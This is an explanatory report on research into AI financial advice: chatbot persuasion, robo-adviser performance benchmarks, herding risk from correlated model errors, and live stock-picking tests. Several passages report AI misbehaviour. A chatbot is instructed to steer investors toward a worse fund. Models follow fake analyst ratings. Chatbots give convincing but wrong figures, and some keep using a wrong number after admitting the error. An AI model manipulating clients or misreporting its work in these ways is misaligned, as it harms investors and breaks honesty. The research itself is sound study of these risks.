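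In a separate study, beliefs were still measurably weaker ten days after the correction, though people had typically become unsure of the misconception rather than convinced that it was false. When the chatbot's explanations were too simple for a person's stated level of financial knowledge, they reduced agreement with the misconception by about 29 points less than explanations matched to that level, and people found them less credible. Explanations above that level worked about as well as matched ones.

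Ross and colleagues measured beliefs, so we don't know whether anyone later invested differently. Their chatbot also had an advantage that an ordinary adviser lacks, because the researchers had already decided which beliefs were wrong. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot was similarly instructed to persuade, and it was effective whether or not it promoted the better fund.

### A banker's approval

Firms can also increase uptake by involving a person. Yang and colleagues tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The AI was a neural network that predicted whether a borrower would default, and it was right for 73% of the loans in a test.

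Twenty-seven bankers saw the AI's risk ratings and then made their own recommendations about whether to invest. Their recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

In autumn 2021 the researchers approached customers at two branches and showed them ten loans. For each loan, customers received €100 to invest or keep, and at least a tenth of the participants would be paid the outcome of one of their decisions. They made each decision once alone and again after receiving advice. The advice came from the AI, from a banker who had worked with the AI, or from a banker whose use of AI the researchers did not mention.

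Among the 130 customers in the analysis, those who knew that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those advised by the AI alone. The difference was larger for risky loans and not statistically clear for safer ones. Some recommendations differed between the groups, but on the four loans with identical advice, customers still followed it more often when a banker was involved (79% of the time, against 68% for the AI alone). Whether customers were told about the AI's role alongside the banker made no clear difference. They therefore seem to have responded to the banker's involvement rather than to a belief that a banker and an AI together are more accurate. An online follow-up experiment suggested that emotional trust was the main reason.

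Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker involved. They used a logarithmic scale, on which avoiding a near-total loss counts for far more than earning a little extra, so the average customer did not necessarily make 45% more money. The gain also depended on the quality of the advice, which was right for seven of the ten loans. The researchers warn that customers could end up worse off if a banker's involvement led them to trust an unreliable AI.

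Other studies have produced mixed results on whether people prefer human or AI advice. The Ontario experiment found no clear difference, and Greubel and colleagues cite research by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow ChatGPT than a financial professional. The setting may explain some of the variation, since the human adviser in Ontario was only a name on a screen, whereas the German customers were in their own bank.

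### People who overrule the software

If people who reject or change an AI's recommendation get worse results than people who accept it, their intervention may be the cause. But the difference may also come from selection bias, since people who intervene may be more confident or more inclined to take risks.

The Korean experiment shows that such differences exist. Afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had held such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios as much as other people did, but less of the change was toward the recommendation. Since they answered the question after making their decision, some may have been justifying it.

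A fairer test compares the same person with and without the intervention. Bianchi and Brière made that comparison for the French savers and found that keeping control cost them little on average. In the British experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues, some investors were randomly assigned to carry out the recommendations themselves, and doing so cost them much more.

The results differ partly because the recommendations did. The British software recommended the best possible portfolio by design, so every departure from it was a mistake. The French software only brought savers back to a target mix, and missing that target by a little for a few months need not cost anything. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, everyone who rejected a chatbot that promoted the worse fund was better off. Overruling an adviser is therefore not always a mistake, and a service that makes its advice difficult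 to overrule protects clients only if that advice is good.

### How good must advice be to be worth following?

The results for the neutral chatbot make it possible to estimate how often it would have to promote the better fund to do more good than harm. If it does so in a share q of conversations, the expected share of correct choices is:

87.2% × q + 34.4% × (1 − q)

In the experiment, 63.7% of people chose correctly without advice, compared with 87.2% when the chatbot was right and 34.4% when it was wrong. The break-even point is (63.7 − 34.4) / (87.2 − 34.4) = 0.55, so the chatbot has to be right in more than 55% of conversations for people to choose correctly more often with it than without it. This calculation counts correct choices, not money, and applies only to choices like the one in the experiment.

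| | Chatbot right 70% of the time | Chatbot right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who follow its advice | 81% | 74% |
| Investors who choose the better fund | 71% | 56% |
| Change compared with no advice | 8 points better | 8 points worse |

Most investors follow the chatbot whether it promotes the better fund, which helps them, or the worse one, which harms them. Their satisfaction would also be a weak indicator of whether the advice was good. On a scale from 1 to 5, investors rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

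## Does automated advice make investors move together?

Robo-advisers have made their clients' portfolios more alike, and AI chatbots tend to favour the same stocks. But there is almost no direct evidence that robo-advisers have made investors trade together on a scale that moves prices, and the evidence about chatbots is indirect.

Investors are herding only if they make the same trades at the same time. Having similar portfolios or making similar errors is not enough. If Anna and her neighbour own the same three index funds, holding them has no effect on the market. If both overestimate how fast chipmakers will grow, one may act on that error in March and the other never. When investors do trade together, the effect depends on how much they trade. If 1,000 people like Anna each sold $855 of American stocks on the same morning, they would sell $855,000 in a market where investors trade hundreds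 of billions of dollars a day.

### How alike Vanguard's clients became

Rossi and Utkus found that a year before joining Vanguard's hybrid adviser, clients at the 10th percentile had 25% of their portfolio in stocks, and those at the 90th had 100%. After they joined, those percentiles were 40% and 85%. The table compares clients one month before joining and six months after.

| Range from the 10th to the 90th percentile | Before | After |
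|---|---|---|
| Stocks, as a share of the portfolio | 15% to 92% | 39% to 85% |
| Index funds, as a share of mutual fund money | 0% to 97% | 54% to 100% |
| Foreign funds, as a share of mutual fund money | 0% to 29% | 18% to 39% |
| Yearly fund expenses | 4 to 51 basis points | 7 to 14 basis points |

The first row starts at 15% and not 25% because many clients built up cash just before joining.

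Clients also came to own the same funds. About 72% of their wealth was in a few index funds of American stocks (28%), foreign stocks (18%), American bonds (15%) and foreign bonds (11%).

Much of this similarity is good for clients. Few people gain from paying 51 basis points for funds when similar ones cost 14, or have a good reason to own no foreign stocks. The fall in idiosyncratic risk described earlier also suggests that at least some of the old differences between portfolios were not worth keeping. It is harder to judge whether clients should hold similar shares of their money in stocks, because someone with a secure pension can take more risk than someone without one. Vanguard's software kept some differences by putting each client on one of five paths, depending on risk tolerance and time horizon, but it may have removed others that suited the clients.

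### Why rebalancing may calm the market

Similar portfolios lead to similar trades, because the software restores each client's target mix of assets after prices move. After a large market move, Vanguard's quarterly checks can trigger the same kind of trade for many clients within a short period. These trades are herding in the strict sense, but they go against the price movement, because rebalancing sells what has risen and buys what has fallen.

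Suppose the $115 billion that Vanguard's service managed in early 2019 was 59% in stocks, like the average client's portfolio. If stocks fell by 10% and the other holdings kept their value, stocks would make up $61.1 billion of the remaining $108.2 billion, or 56%. Getting back to 59% would take about $2.8 billion of purchases. The American stock market was then worth roughly $30 trillion, so the purchases would equal about 0.01% of its value and would support prices only very slightly.

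This calming effect is more reliable when software makes the trades. In the British experiment, Lambrecht and colleagues found that robo-advice brought people's rebalancing closer to the ideal, especially when the software rebalanced for them by default. The French savers, who had to approve each change, often did nothing when markets fell. GPT-5.2 rarely recommended rebalancing.

Clients could also force a service to sell in a crash, whatever its model recommended, if enough of them withdrew their money. Lambrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which many people copied investors who had succeeded by taking a lot of risk. They speculate that people who can choose among several robo-advisers may chase past returns in the same way. If so, investors would crowd into the riskiest service after a good year, even if its software did not trade on trends.

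### The search for herding by robo-advisers

A robo-adviser can trade for thousands of clients at once. SoFi Wealth bought its parent company's funds for about 20,000 accounts on one day, but the SEC's case was not about any effect on prices.

The most direct claim of herding comes from South Korea. In Development Asia's *Managing Herding Risks in the Republic of Korea's Robo-Advisory Market*, the economist Nayul Kim measures how far each Korean robo-adviser's daily return is from the average, then averages those distances. The distances normally grow as market movements get larger, but in Korea their growth slowed during market shocks, which Kim calls "a clear sign of herding".

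It is unclear whether automated advice makes investors move together, because their returns can converge without any trades. Suppose one portfolio has 40% in stocks, another has 80%, and the rest of each is in bonds. If stocks fall by 1% and bonds don't move, the portfolios lose 0.4% and 0.8%, so each is 0.2 points from the average. If stocks fall by 5% instead, each is 1 point from the average. But if bonds also fall by 2%, the losses are 3.2% and 4.4%, and each portfolio is only 0.6 points from the average. A herding measure based on distance from the average return would indicate herding, although nobody had bought or sold anything.

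Korean robo-advisers also managed little money. In early 2026, those that had passed an official test managed about 1.25 trillion won ($885 million) for more than 380,000 clients. Even if all these accounts had traded together, they could hardly have moved a stock market worth thousands of trillions of won.

*Judge me on my losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) has better data for this purpose, covering investors' daily holdings and trades on an online platform during the 2020 crash. But it examines whether people who used a robo-adviser got better results, not whether their trades affected the market.

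There is therefore no good evidence that robo-advisers have worsened a market fall. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers have rarely had the data to check. They would need the timing, direction and size of trades by clients of several services, and the same data for similar investors without a robo-adviser. They could then test whether the clients' trades were more alike than the other investors' trades, measure what share of all trading in the same funds they made up, and see whether prices moved and later reversed. A reversal would suggest that the trades had pushed prices away from what the news justified. Researchers would also have to separate trades caused by deposits and withdrawals from rebalancing trades, because panicking clients and rebalancing software push prices in opposite directions.

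### Chatbots that make the same mistakes

Different chatbots can make the same mistakes. For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. In 189 cases, all three models recommended either buying or selling the same stock on the same day. They unanimously recommended buying in 97.0% of these cases when markets were calm and in 95.6% after the market had fallen.

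The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The majority was correct about 59.9% of the time. Zhang calculates that the majority of three equally accurate models with independent errors would be correct 64.9% of the time.

A short formula shows how much information correlated opinions contain. Suppose each of n opinions has an error with variance V, and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the opinions then has an error with variance:

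V × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The average of m independent opinions has an error with variance V / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For Zhang's three models, m = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03, so their three opinions are equivalent to little more than one independent opinion. When there are many opinions, even a much weaker correlation makes m far smaller than the number of opinions. With 1,000 opinions and a correlation of 0.3, m = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 300.7 = 3.3. Ten such opinions already give m = 2.7, and adding more can never raise m above 1 / 0.3 = 3.33.

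Shared errors also matter to a market, because they do not cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 investors buys too much or too little of a stock, typically by $100. If their errors are independent, the total is typically off by $100 × √1,000, or about $3,200. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the total is typically off by about $55,000, or 17 times as much. But these errors put pressure on prices only if investors act on them at about the same time.

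Zhang's correlation probably overstates how alike the models are. Models that almost always recommend buying will be right and wrong together, whatever their reasons. The count also leaves out recommendations to hold, so it misses some disagreement. Of all DeepSeek's recommendations to buy or sell, 27.5% were to sell, compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 1.8% of Claude's. Zhang chose the stocks and added to the list during the study. The result is good evidence of shared optimism about well-known technology companies, but weak evidence about investment advice in general. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, found substantial differences when six models predicted stock returns from news headlines.

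### Deference to analysts

Shared optimism may come partly from what chatbots read. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 18 models 8,868 reports by professional stock analysts and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The analysts had rated 72% of the cases bullish and 0.3% bearish.

GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst 87.4% of the time when the researchers removed the report's opening sentence, which contained the analyst's rating. When they left the sentence in, the two ratings matched 94.6% of the time, so including it more than halved the disagreement. Models also tended to follow fake ratings that contradicted the rest of the report.

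Most of the agreement did not depend on seeing the rating, probably because an analyst who likes a company writes a favourable report about it. Even with the analyst's rating visible, the models' ratings matched how the stocks later performed only about 33% of the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing among three options.

Chatbots that search the web may find the same few articles for many users. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* found in a simulation that AI trading agents retrieving the same documents can herd even when they cannot communicate.

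### The same famous companies

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested which stocks models favour when the evidence is balanced. They gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling shares in each of 427 S&P 500 companies, and asked for each decision ten times. A model scored 0 if it chose to buy five times and sell five times, and 1 if it always made the same choice.

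Most models scored higher for larger companies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. The score doesn't depend on whether a model chose to buy or sell, so a model that always chose to sell Apple would also score 1. Lee and colleagues describe the higher scores as a preference for large companies, but they show only that most models chose more consistently when the company was large, perhaps because their training data contained more about large companies.

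The models' answers differed more on industries. DeepSeek-V3's were firmest on technology companies, and those of Alibaba's Qwen3 were firmest on utilities. Most models' answers also favored arguments for betting against a recent price trend.

Models behaved differently when they could choose any stocks. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day, starting in August 2025, for portfolios that would beat a market index over the next year. The models mostly chose large companies whose shares had recently risen. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying all the models "recommend holding a small number of assets".

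ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty investments and put 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini's portfolios had a median of only 4.5 stocks. On average, chipmakers made up 40.9% of the portfolios. According to a summary of *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, news coverage strongly influenced the choices, and the recommended companies had received almost ten times as many news articles as the average company. The portfolios typically moved by 1.6% when the market moved by 1%. Over six months they beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points, but they did not clearly beat stocks with similar characteristics.

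The request to beat the market probably explains part of this, because beating the market requires holding something different from it. GPT-5.2 recommended few individual stocks when it answered ordinary people's questions, so the study is better evidence about users who want stock tips than about those who want help with their savings.

Users who followed such tips could lose money at the same time even if they didn't trade at the same time. Zhang reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 47.1% between October 7 and November 20, 2026. Someone with 18% to 20% of their portfolio in Nvidia at the start would have lost about 9% of the portfolio's value from that stock.

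### What happened when ChatGPT stopped working

The closest evidence on simultaneous trades comes from ChatGPT outages. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. She compared trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Simpler comparisons can mislead because people ask chatbots about stocks that are already in the news. Studying outages avoids this problem because the stock market does not usually cause them.

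| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Trading volume of ordinary investors | −5.6% |
| Overall volatility | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to single companies | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. The strongest common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at other times. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by ordinary investors tended to precede a price fall that soon reversed, which suggests overreaction. This tendency was weaker during outages. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and turns separate mistakes into a risk for the whole market.

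The results are suggestive, but some are hard to explain by herding among ordinary investors. During the outages, these investors' trading fell by only 5.6%, yet volatility shared by the whole market fell by more than a quarter. Professionals also use ChatGPT, and with only 21 outages, a few unusually quiet days could have affected the results. There was no clear change in the most direct measure of herding, which is how far ordinary investors' orders leaned towards buying or selling. The study also has no records of individual accounts or of what people asked, so it cannot show that anyone traded because of a chatbot's answer.

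Other research points to benefits. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses ChatGPT outages and finds signs that prices absorb information more slowly during them. In its theoretical model, chatbots first make markets more efficient by helping people trade on real information, then less efficient as more users share the same errors. Even-Tov and colleagues, whom He cites, studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found that the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. This suggests that ChatGPT had helped people diversify, but it doesn't show whether they traded at the same time.

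### What officials fear

According to He, the Bank of England warned in 2025 that AI could cause herding, as the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board had in 2024. They worry that many investors will rely on the same few models, receive similar signals and trade in the same direction. Herding would be worse if one or a few tools dominated the market, and He cites an estimate that ChatGPT accounted for 77% of traffic to the leading generative AI tools in April 2025.

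Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* reports a warning from economists at the European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro-area countries in financial trouble. They expect AI platforms to make investing easier for ordinary people but also to create "new sources of volatility and systemic risk". One of their concerns is "vibe trading", in which people rely on chatbot prompts to invest. VoxEU's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) recommends competition and consumer protection policies, along with changes to how regulators supervise financial firms. Development Asia reports calls for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for disruptions that AI might cause.

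These are warnings about what could happen. He, whose study supports them, says that evidence remains scarce.

### Do different prompts and partial uptake prevent herding?

One reply to these warnings is that users ask different questions, and many do not follow the answers.

Different instructions can produce different behaviour. In a simulated stock market, Lopez-Lira (2025) found that language models consistently traded as value investors, trend followers or market makers, depending on their prompts. Changing one answer about risk also produced large swings in the recommended share of stocks. But Carlin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the wording and tone of a request made no difference to the models' responses. Differences between users may therefore affect how much they put in stocks more than which stocks they buy.

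Models may also follow the crowd less than people do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with AI agents and found that the agents relied mainly on their private information, and less on market trends than humans did. The agents could still herd when instructed to maximise profit. The experiments also don't address the main worry about chatbots, because people who ask the same model about the same news may have no separate private information to rely on. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that AI agents in simulated auctions showed some of the classic behavioural patterns of human investors.

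Investors who follow the same advice only in part can still move together, but they move less money. Suppose that in one week, one investor in ten asks a chatbot what to do, and it tells them all to move 10% of their savings out of stocks. If they have average savings and follow the advice exactly, they move 1% of all investors' savings. If they instead make 37% of the recommended change on average, the rate measured in South Korea, they move 0.37%. Sales of that size within a week could still affect prices.

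So far, the advice seems unlikely to be that uniform or to cause that kind of selling. Few American adults have made an investment based on what they learned from AI, and they presumably did so at different times. Zhang's models mostly recommended buying even after the market had fallen, so they seem more likely to push up the prices of popular stocks than to start a panic. The stocks they recommend are also mostly those of very large companies, whose prices move least in response to a given amount of buying.

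Some people ignore a chatbot's advice or delay acting on it, which limits the advice's effect on the market. AI agents that trade without asking for approval, which Robinhood customers can now use, could remove this limit if many people used them, because they carry out their whole recommendation immediately.

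## Which measures of an adviser's success mislead?

All the common measures can mislead, because an adviser can do well on any of them without leaving its clients better off. Returns depend heavily on luck and on the period chosen. Fees, holdings and assets describe the service. Satisfaction and uptake measure only whether people like the advice or act on it.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

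A portfolio's raw return is the percentage by which it grew. Clients care about it because it is what they earned, but most of it comes from what markets did and how much of the portfolio was in stocks. Comparing the portfolio with a benchmark, a standard portfolio of similar risk, removes much of the market's influence but not the effect of luck.

Suppose an adviser truly adds 1 percentage point a year, and the yearly gap between its account and the benchmark has a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers often judge such a gap by its t-statistic, the average gap divided by the uncertainty in that average, and usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out luck. After n years, the expected value is:

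t = 1 / (10 / √n) = √n / 10

Suppose a good adviser beats its benchmark by an average of one-tenth of the standard deviation of the yearly gap between their returns. After n years, the expected t-statistic is about √n/10, so it takes 400 years to reach 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the yearly gaps are independent and follow a bell curve, this adviser would trail its benchmark in 46% of years and would still have a 31% chance of being behind after 25 years.

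A robo-adviser that holds index funds usually stays close to its benchmark. If the gap between their annual returns has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 16 years would be enough to detect an average gain of 1 point a year. But robo-advisers often differ by less than that, and detecting a gain of 0.25 points, about the size of a typical advisory fee, would take 256 years.

Adding clients helps little if they own similar portfolios, because they are lucky or unlucky together. By the formula used earlier for correlated opinions, 1,000 clients whose gaps have a correlation of 0.9 provide as much information as 1.11 independent clients. That shortens the wait from 400 years to 360, and even a million clients would barely shorten it further.

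### The Robo Report and its benchmark

The American advisory firm Condor Capital compares robo-advisers in its Robo Report by opening accounts with real money at many services and tracking their returns after fees. *The Robo Report (R) Edition 39 Covering the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) covers 34 accounts at 24 providers.

The accounts hold different proportions of stocks, so their raw returns are not comparable. David Goldstone, who works on the report, explained the solution in Advisor Perspectives' *Perspective on Robo Advisor Performance* (2020). The publisher builds one portfolio of stocks and one of bonds from cheap index funds, based on what robo-advisers hold on average. It then mixes the two to match each account's proportion of stocks and calls the result a normalised benchmark.

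According to the *2019Q4 Robo Report and Robo Ranking* (2020), the stock portion of the benchmark was 62% American and 38% foreign at the end of 2019. The benchmark for an account with 70% in stocks was therefore 43.4% American stocks, 26.6% foreign stocks and 30% bonds. If that account returned 12% and its benchmark 11%, it did less well than an account with 50% in stocks that returned 10% when its benchmark returned 8.5%, because it beat its benchmark by 1 percentage point rather than 1.5.

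One article used the benchmark to argue that robo-advisers perform poorly. Goldstone objected that the benchmark is meant for comparing robo-advisers with each other, and that clients' real alternatives are managing their own money, buying a balanced fund or paying a human adviser. He is right that trailing the benchmark doesn't show that clients would have done better with one of those alternatives. But anyone can buy the benchmark's funds, so a lasting shortfall costs money to a client who would otherwise have bought them.

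The rankings also leave out some services. An eight-year ranking excludes any that closed during those years, and firms can refuse to take part. According to InvestmentNews' *When it comes to investment returns, not all robos measure up*, Wealthfront closed Condor Capital's account and accused the firm of misrepresenting its methods and returns to CNBC. The Robo Report later tracked a different Wealthfront account.

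### One account, four verdicts

*Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review* gives the Robo Report's results for an account at Charles Schwab's robo-adviser with about 60% in stocks.

| Period ending March 31, 2026 | Return compared with the normalised benchmark |
|---|---|
| One year | +1.90 percentage points |
| Three years | −0.52 points |
| Five years | −0.09 points |
| Eight years | −0.77 points |

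If the figures for longer periods are yearly averages, as they are in the Robo Report's own tables, the account trailed by about 1.7 points a year in the two years before its good year.

Schwab ranked first among the robo-advisers over the single year. Condor Capital attributes this to foreign stocks, which made up 49% of the account's stocks, against an average of 33% among its peers. The S&P 500 returned 17.8% that year, while foreign stock indexes returned 22.0% for developed markets and 30.3% for emerging ones, a lead of 4.2 to 12.5 points. By a rough calculation, the extra foreign stocks were 9.6% of Schwab's account, so they explain between 0.4 and 1.2 points of its 1.90-point lead.

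The same strategy had looked poor shortly before. *2024Q3 Robo Report* (Jones, Goldstone and Schapiro, 2024) placed Schwab among the worst performers over the seven years to September 2024, when American stocks did far better than foreign ones. SigFig ranked first for the year to March 2025 in Condor Capital's *The Robo Report (R) Edition 35 Covering the First Quarter of 2025* (2025) because it held a lot of large, fast-growing American companies.

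The eight-year result is better evidence than the one-year result, but neither is conclusive. If the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, an average shortfall of 0.77 points a year over eight years has a t-statistic of about −1.1. The arithmetic of cash drag is a stronger reason to expect Schwab's cash to cost clients money over long periods. But Charles Schwab reports that cash was among the few assets that avoided losses in the third quarter of 2026, so a ranking for that quarter could make a large cash holding look wise.

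The choice of benchmark matters as much as the period. According to the review, the benchmark uses the same funds as the account, but Goldstone describes the same set of funds for every robo-adviser. His description is more credible, since he helps produce the report. The difference matters because a benchmark made of Schwab's own funds would hide the effect of choosing them. The Daily Upside's *Playing the Benchmarking Game With Allan Roth* gives an extreme example. An investor learns nothing by comparing Nvidia's shares with an index that contains only Nvidia.

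### When a backtest contains the answers

A backtest applies a strategy to past data to see what it would have earned. Language models can have an unintended, unfair advantage in a backtest because their training data may include what happened next. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a loan to Kodak to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% on the next trading day, and news outlets covered the jump heavily. A model trained on that coverage can "predict" the rise from memory, which no investor could have done in 2020.

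*DatedGPT* (2026) compared models trained only on text from before the test period with versions that had also seen later text. In trading based on the models' output, seeing later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 for one model, from 3.20 to 3.65 for another, and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a third. A fourth model did not show this pattern. Later text therefore exaggerated the three models' results but did not account for all of them. The increases varied too much to correct other backtests by subtracting a standard figure.

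*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, describes tests that hide company names and dates from the model. This makes it harder for the model to recall what happened, although it might still recognise a famous event from its details. Recording predictions before the events happen rules out such recall.

### Two live tests of stock-picking

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe a live test they ran at Spain's securities regulator from April 2025 to January 2026. Each month they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main stock index. A simulated portfolio for each chatbot then bought the five stocks with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest.

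| How the researchers used the chatbots | Average monthly gain over the index |
|---|---|
| A simple question | 0.35% |
| Detailed instructions on what to calculate | 2.24% |
| Detailed instructions, with people correcting the mistakes | 3.04% |

The first gain was too small, compared with its monthly fluctuations, to distinguish from zero. A gain of this kind would take more than 90 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Most people would also use a chatbot by asking it a simple question.

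The other two gains are large, but they are based on ten monthly observations. With detailed instructions alone, the gain was statistically clear for Gemini and Perplexity but not for ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The last row shows results for the chatbots together with finance experts, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve. The experts sometimes made corrections after the month's trading had begun. They used only information from before the cut-off, but they could have known how prices had moved since.

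*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) also reports large gains, from a test in almost the same months. Each trading day, an AI model searched the web and scored about 1,000 large American stocks. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks returned about 50% in nine months, compared with 26% for the index. After adjustment for common sources of return, the gain had a t-statistic of 2.46.

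This is evidence that the model found useful information, since it had no access to the outcomes. But it comes from one nine-month period when prices rose strongly, and the advantage shrank quickly when the portfolio extended beyond the top few stocks. The model also failed to distinguish future losers from average stocks. That may partly explain the weaker Spanish result with simple questions, because half of those bets were against stocks the chatbots predicted would do badly.

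Both tests used models that developers have since replaced, and the Spanish results improved during the ten months, so current models may pick stocks better.

But even a proven stock-picker can be a bad adviser. Someone who needs $20,000 for a house next spring should not have it in 20 stocks, however well chosen. And because investors together own the whole market, they cannot all beat it. Advice for millions of people has to help them in other ways, such as getting them to save enough, take a suitable amount of risk and pay less in fees and tax. A Schwab spokesman was right to tell InvestmentNews that progress towards long-term goals is "what matters most", though a firm whose returns are under scrutiny has an obvious reason to say so.

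### The limits of the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio improves on raw returns by accounting for risk, but it is just as unstable over short periods. In 2019, the retirement accounts in the *2019Q4 Robo Report and Robo Ranking* had ratios between 1.63 and 2.05. Over 2018 and 2019 together, their ratios were between 0.24 and 0.51. Schwab's fell from 1.71 to 0.27. Including 2018, a bad year, changed the ratios far more than choosing a different robo-adviser would have.

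Predicting returns from a model, as Rossi and Utkus did, avoids this problem but makes the ratio depend on the model's assumptions.

Even a reliable Sharpe ratio would not show whether the client is taking the right amount of risk. Anna's portfolio has an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 10%, which gives a ratio of 0.4 when the safe rate is 3%. If she moved 90% of it into a safe account, her expected return would fall to 3.4% and her volatility to 1%, but the ratio would still be 0.4. At those rates, her $10,000 would grow to about $19,500 in twenty years instead of $38,700.

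### Fees, holdings and assets

An advertised fee is easy to compare, but it covers only part of the cost. Vanguard's clients paid more in total after joining, even though their fund expenses fell. Schwab's service charged no advisory fee but made money from clients' cash. *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review* reports that Schwab's brochure now states that the programme "is not free of charge", yet the review still lists "No fees, commissions, or service charges" as an advantage. The site that published the review may earn a commission when readers sign up for products.

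Even returns after fees may not reflect the fee a new client would pay. Jones and colleagues note that some of the Robo Report's accounts are too small to be charged an advisory fee, were free for the first year, or are still charged an old, lower rate.

The number of holdings in a client's portfolio is a poor measure of diversification, because extra funds may divide up the same companies or add small specialised investments. The review praises Schwab for using up to 20 funds, "a variety that far exceeds what you might find anywhere else". But in 2019 the whole stock portion of the Robo Report's benchmark consisted of two funds, which together owned thousands of companies. Vanguard's clients became better diversified while their average number of holdings fell.

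The assets a service manages indicate whether it can cover its costs and perhaps whether it will survive. But assets also grow when markets rise. A service whose clients held only an S&P 500 fund would have grown by almost 18% in the year to March 2026 without any new deposits. Transfers from a firm's other accounts also add to the total, and so do sales staff who earn bonuses for keeping clients, as at Vanguard.

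Published totals can also be hard to interpret. The review found no current figure for Schwab's robo-adviser alone. The Schwab company that manages the robo-adviser's portfolios reports $1.72 trillion in assets, but that total includes all the company's other funds. Schwab's digital advice services managed nearly $60 billion at the end of 2020.

### Attention, satisfaction and uptake

Logins measure attention, which can be a good or a bad sign. French savers logged in more often and kept closer to their plans. Indian investors also logged in more, but those already diversified paid higher trading fees without better average results. Vanguard clients eventually spent less time on the website, a benefit, because the software was doing the work. A company that counted more logins as success would misjudge two of these three services.

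Satisfaction and trust help keep clients invested, but people can judge only what they can see. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, investors rated a chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 even when it promoted the worse fund.

In the Spanish test, errors were easy to miss because the chatbots' explanations sounded convincing even when the figures in them were wrong. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call this a "fluency trap". One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, to assess the Spanish firm Amadeus. Another calculated a score of 0.71 when the right answer was 0.56. Some admitted a mistake when challenged but kept using the wrong number.

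Advice can help only if people follow it, but uptake, the share of people who do, also measures how persuasive the adviser is. In the Korean experiment, savers partly followed the AI's advice, but there was no detectable difference in Sharpe ratios between the two recommendations. When software carries out trades by default, uptake can be close to 100% because clients do nothing.

### Correct answers to finance questions

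Tests of financial knowledge can identify chatbots that are unfit to give advice. Silverio (2026), in *AI can help build wealth. But it can also be disastrously wrong*, reports that on a test of 100 personal finance questions, AI answered 56% correctly, 27% misleadingly and 17% wrongly. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 on the Japanese professional exams mentioned earlier. Scores vary so much with the model and the questions that no single figure describes the accuracy of AI advice.

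Silverio adds that only 9% of Americans say a chatbot has given them incorrect information, and infers that more than a third receive bad advice without realising it. This does not follow, because a percentage of people can't meaningfully be subtracted from the 44% of answers that were wrong or misleading. The gap still suggests that users miss many errors.

Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose one chatbot gets 95 of 100 questions right, but each of its five errors would cost a user $2,000. Another gets 85 right, and each of its 15 errors would cost $50. The first has the better score, but its errors would cost $10,000 in total, compared with $750 for the second.

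In the Spanish test, ChatGPT, when asked a simple question, correctly predicted whether a stock would beat the index 56.9% of the time, the best result of the four chatbots. Yet its portfolio was the only one to trail the index, by an average of 0.72% a month. Luck or the scoring method could explain a shortfall of that size. Each stock counts equally towards accuracy, whereas the portfolio's return depended on ten stocks and on how far their prices moved.

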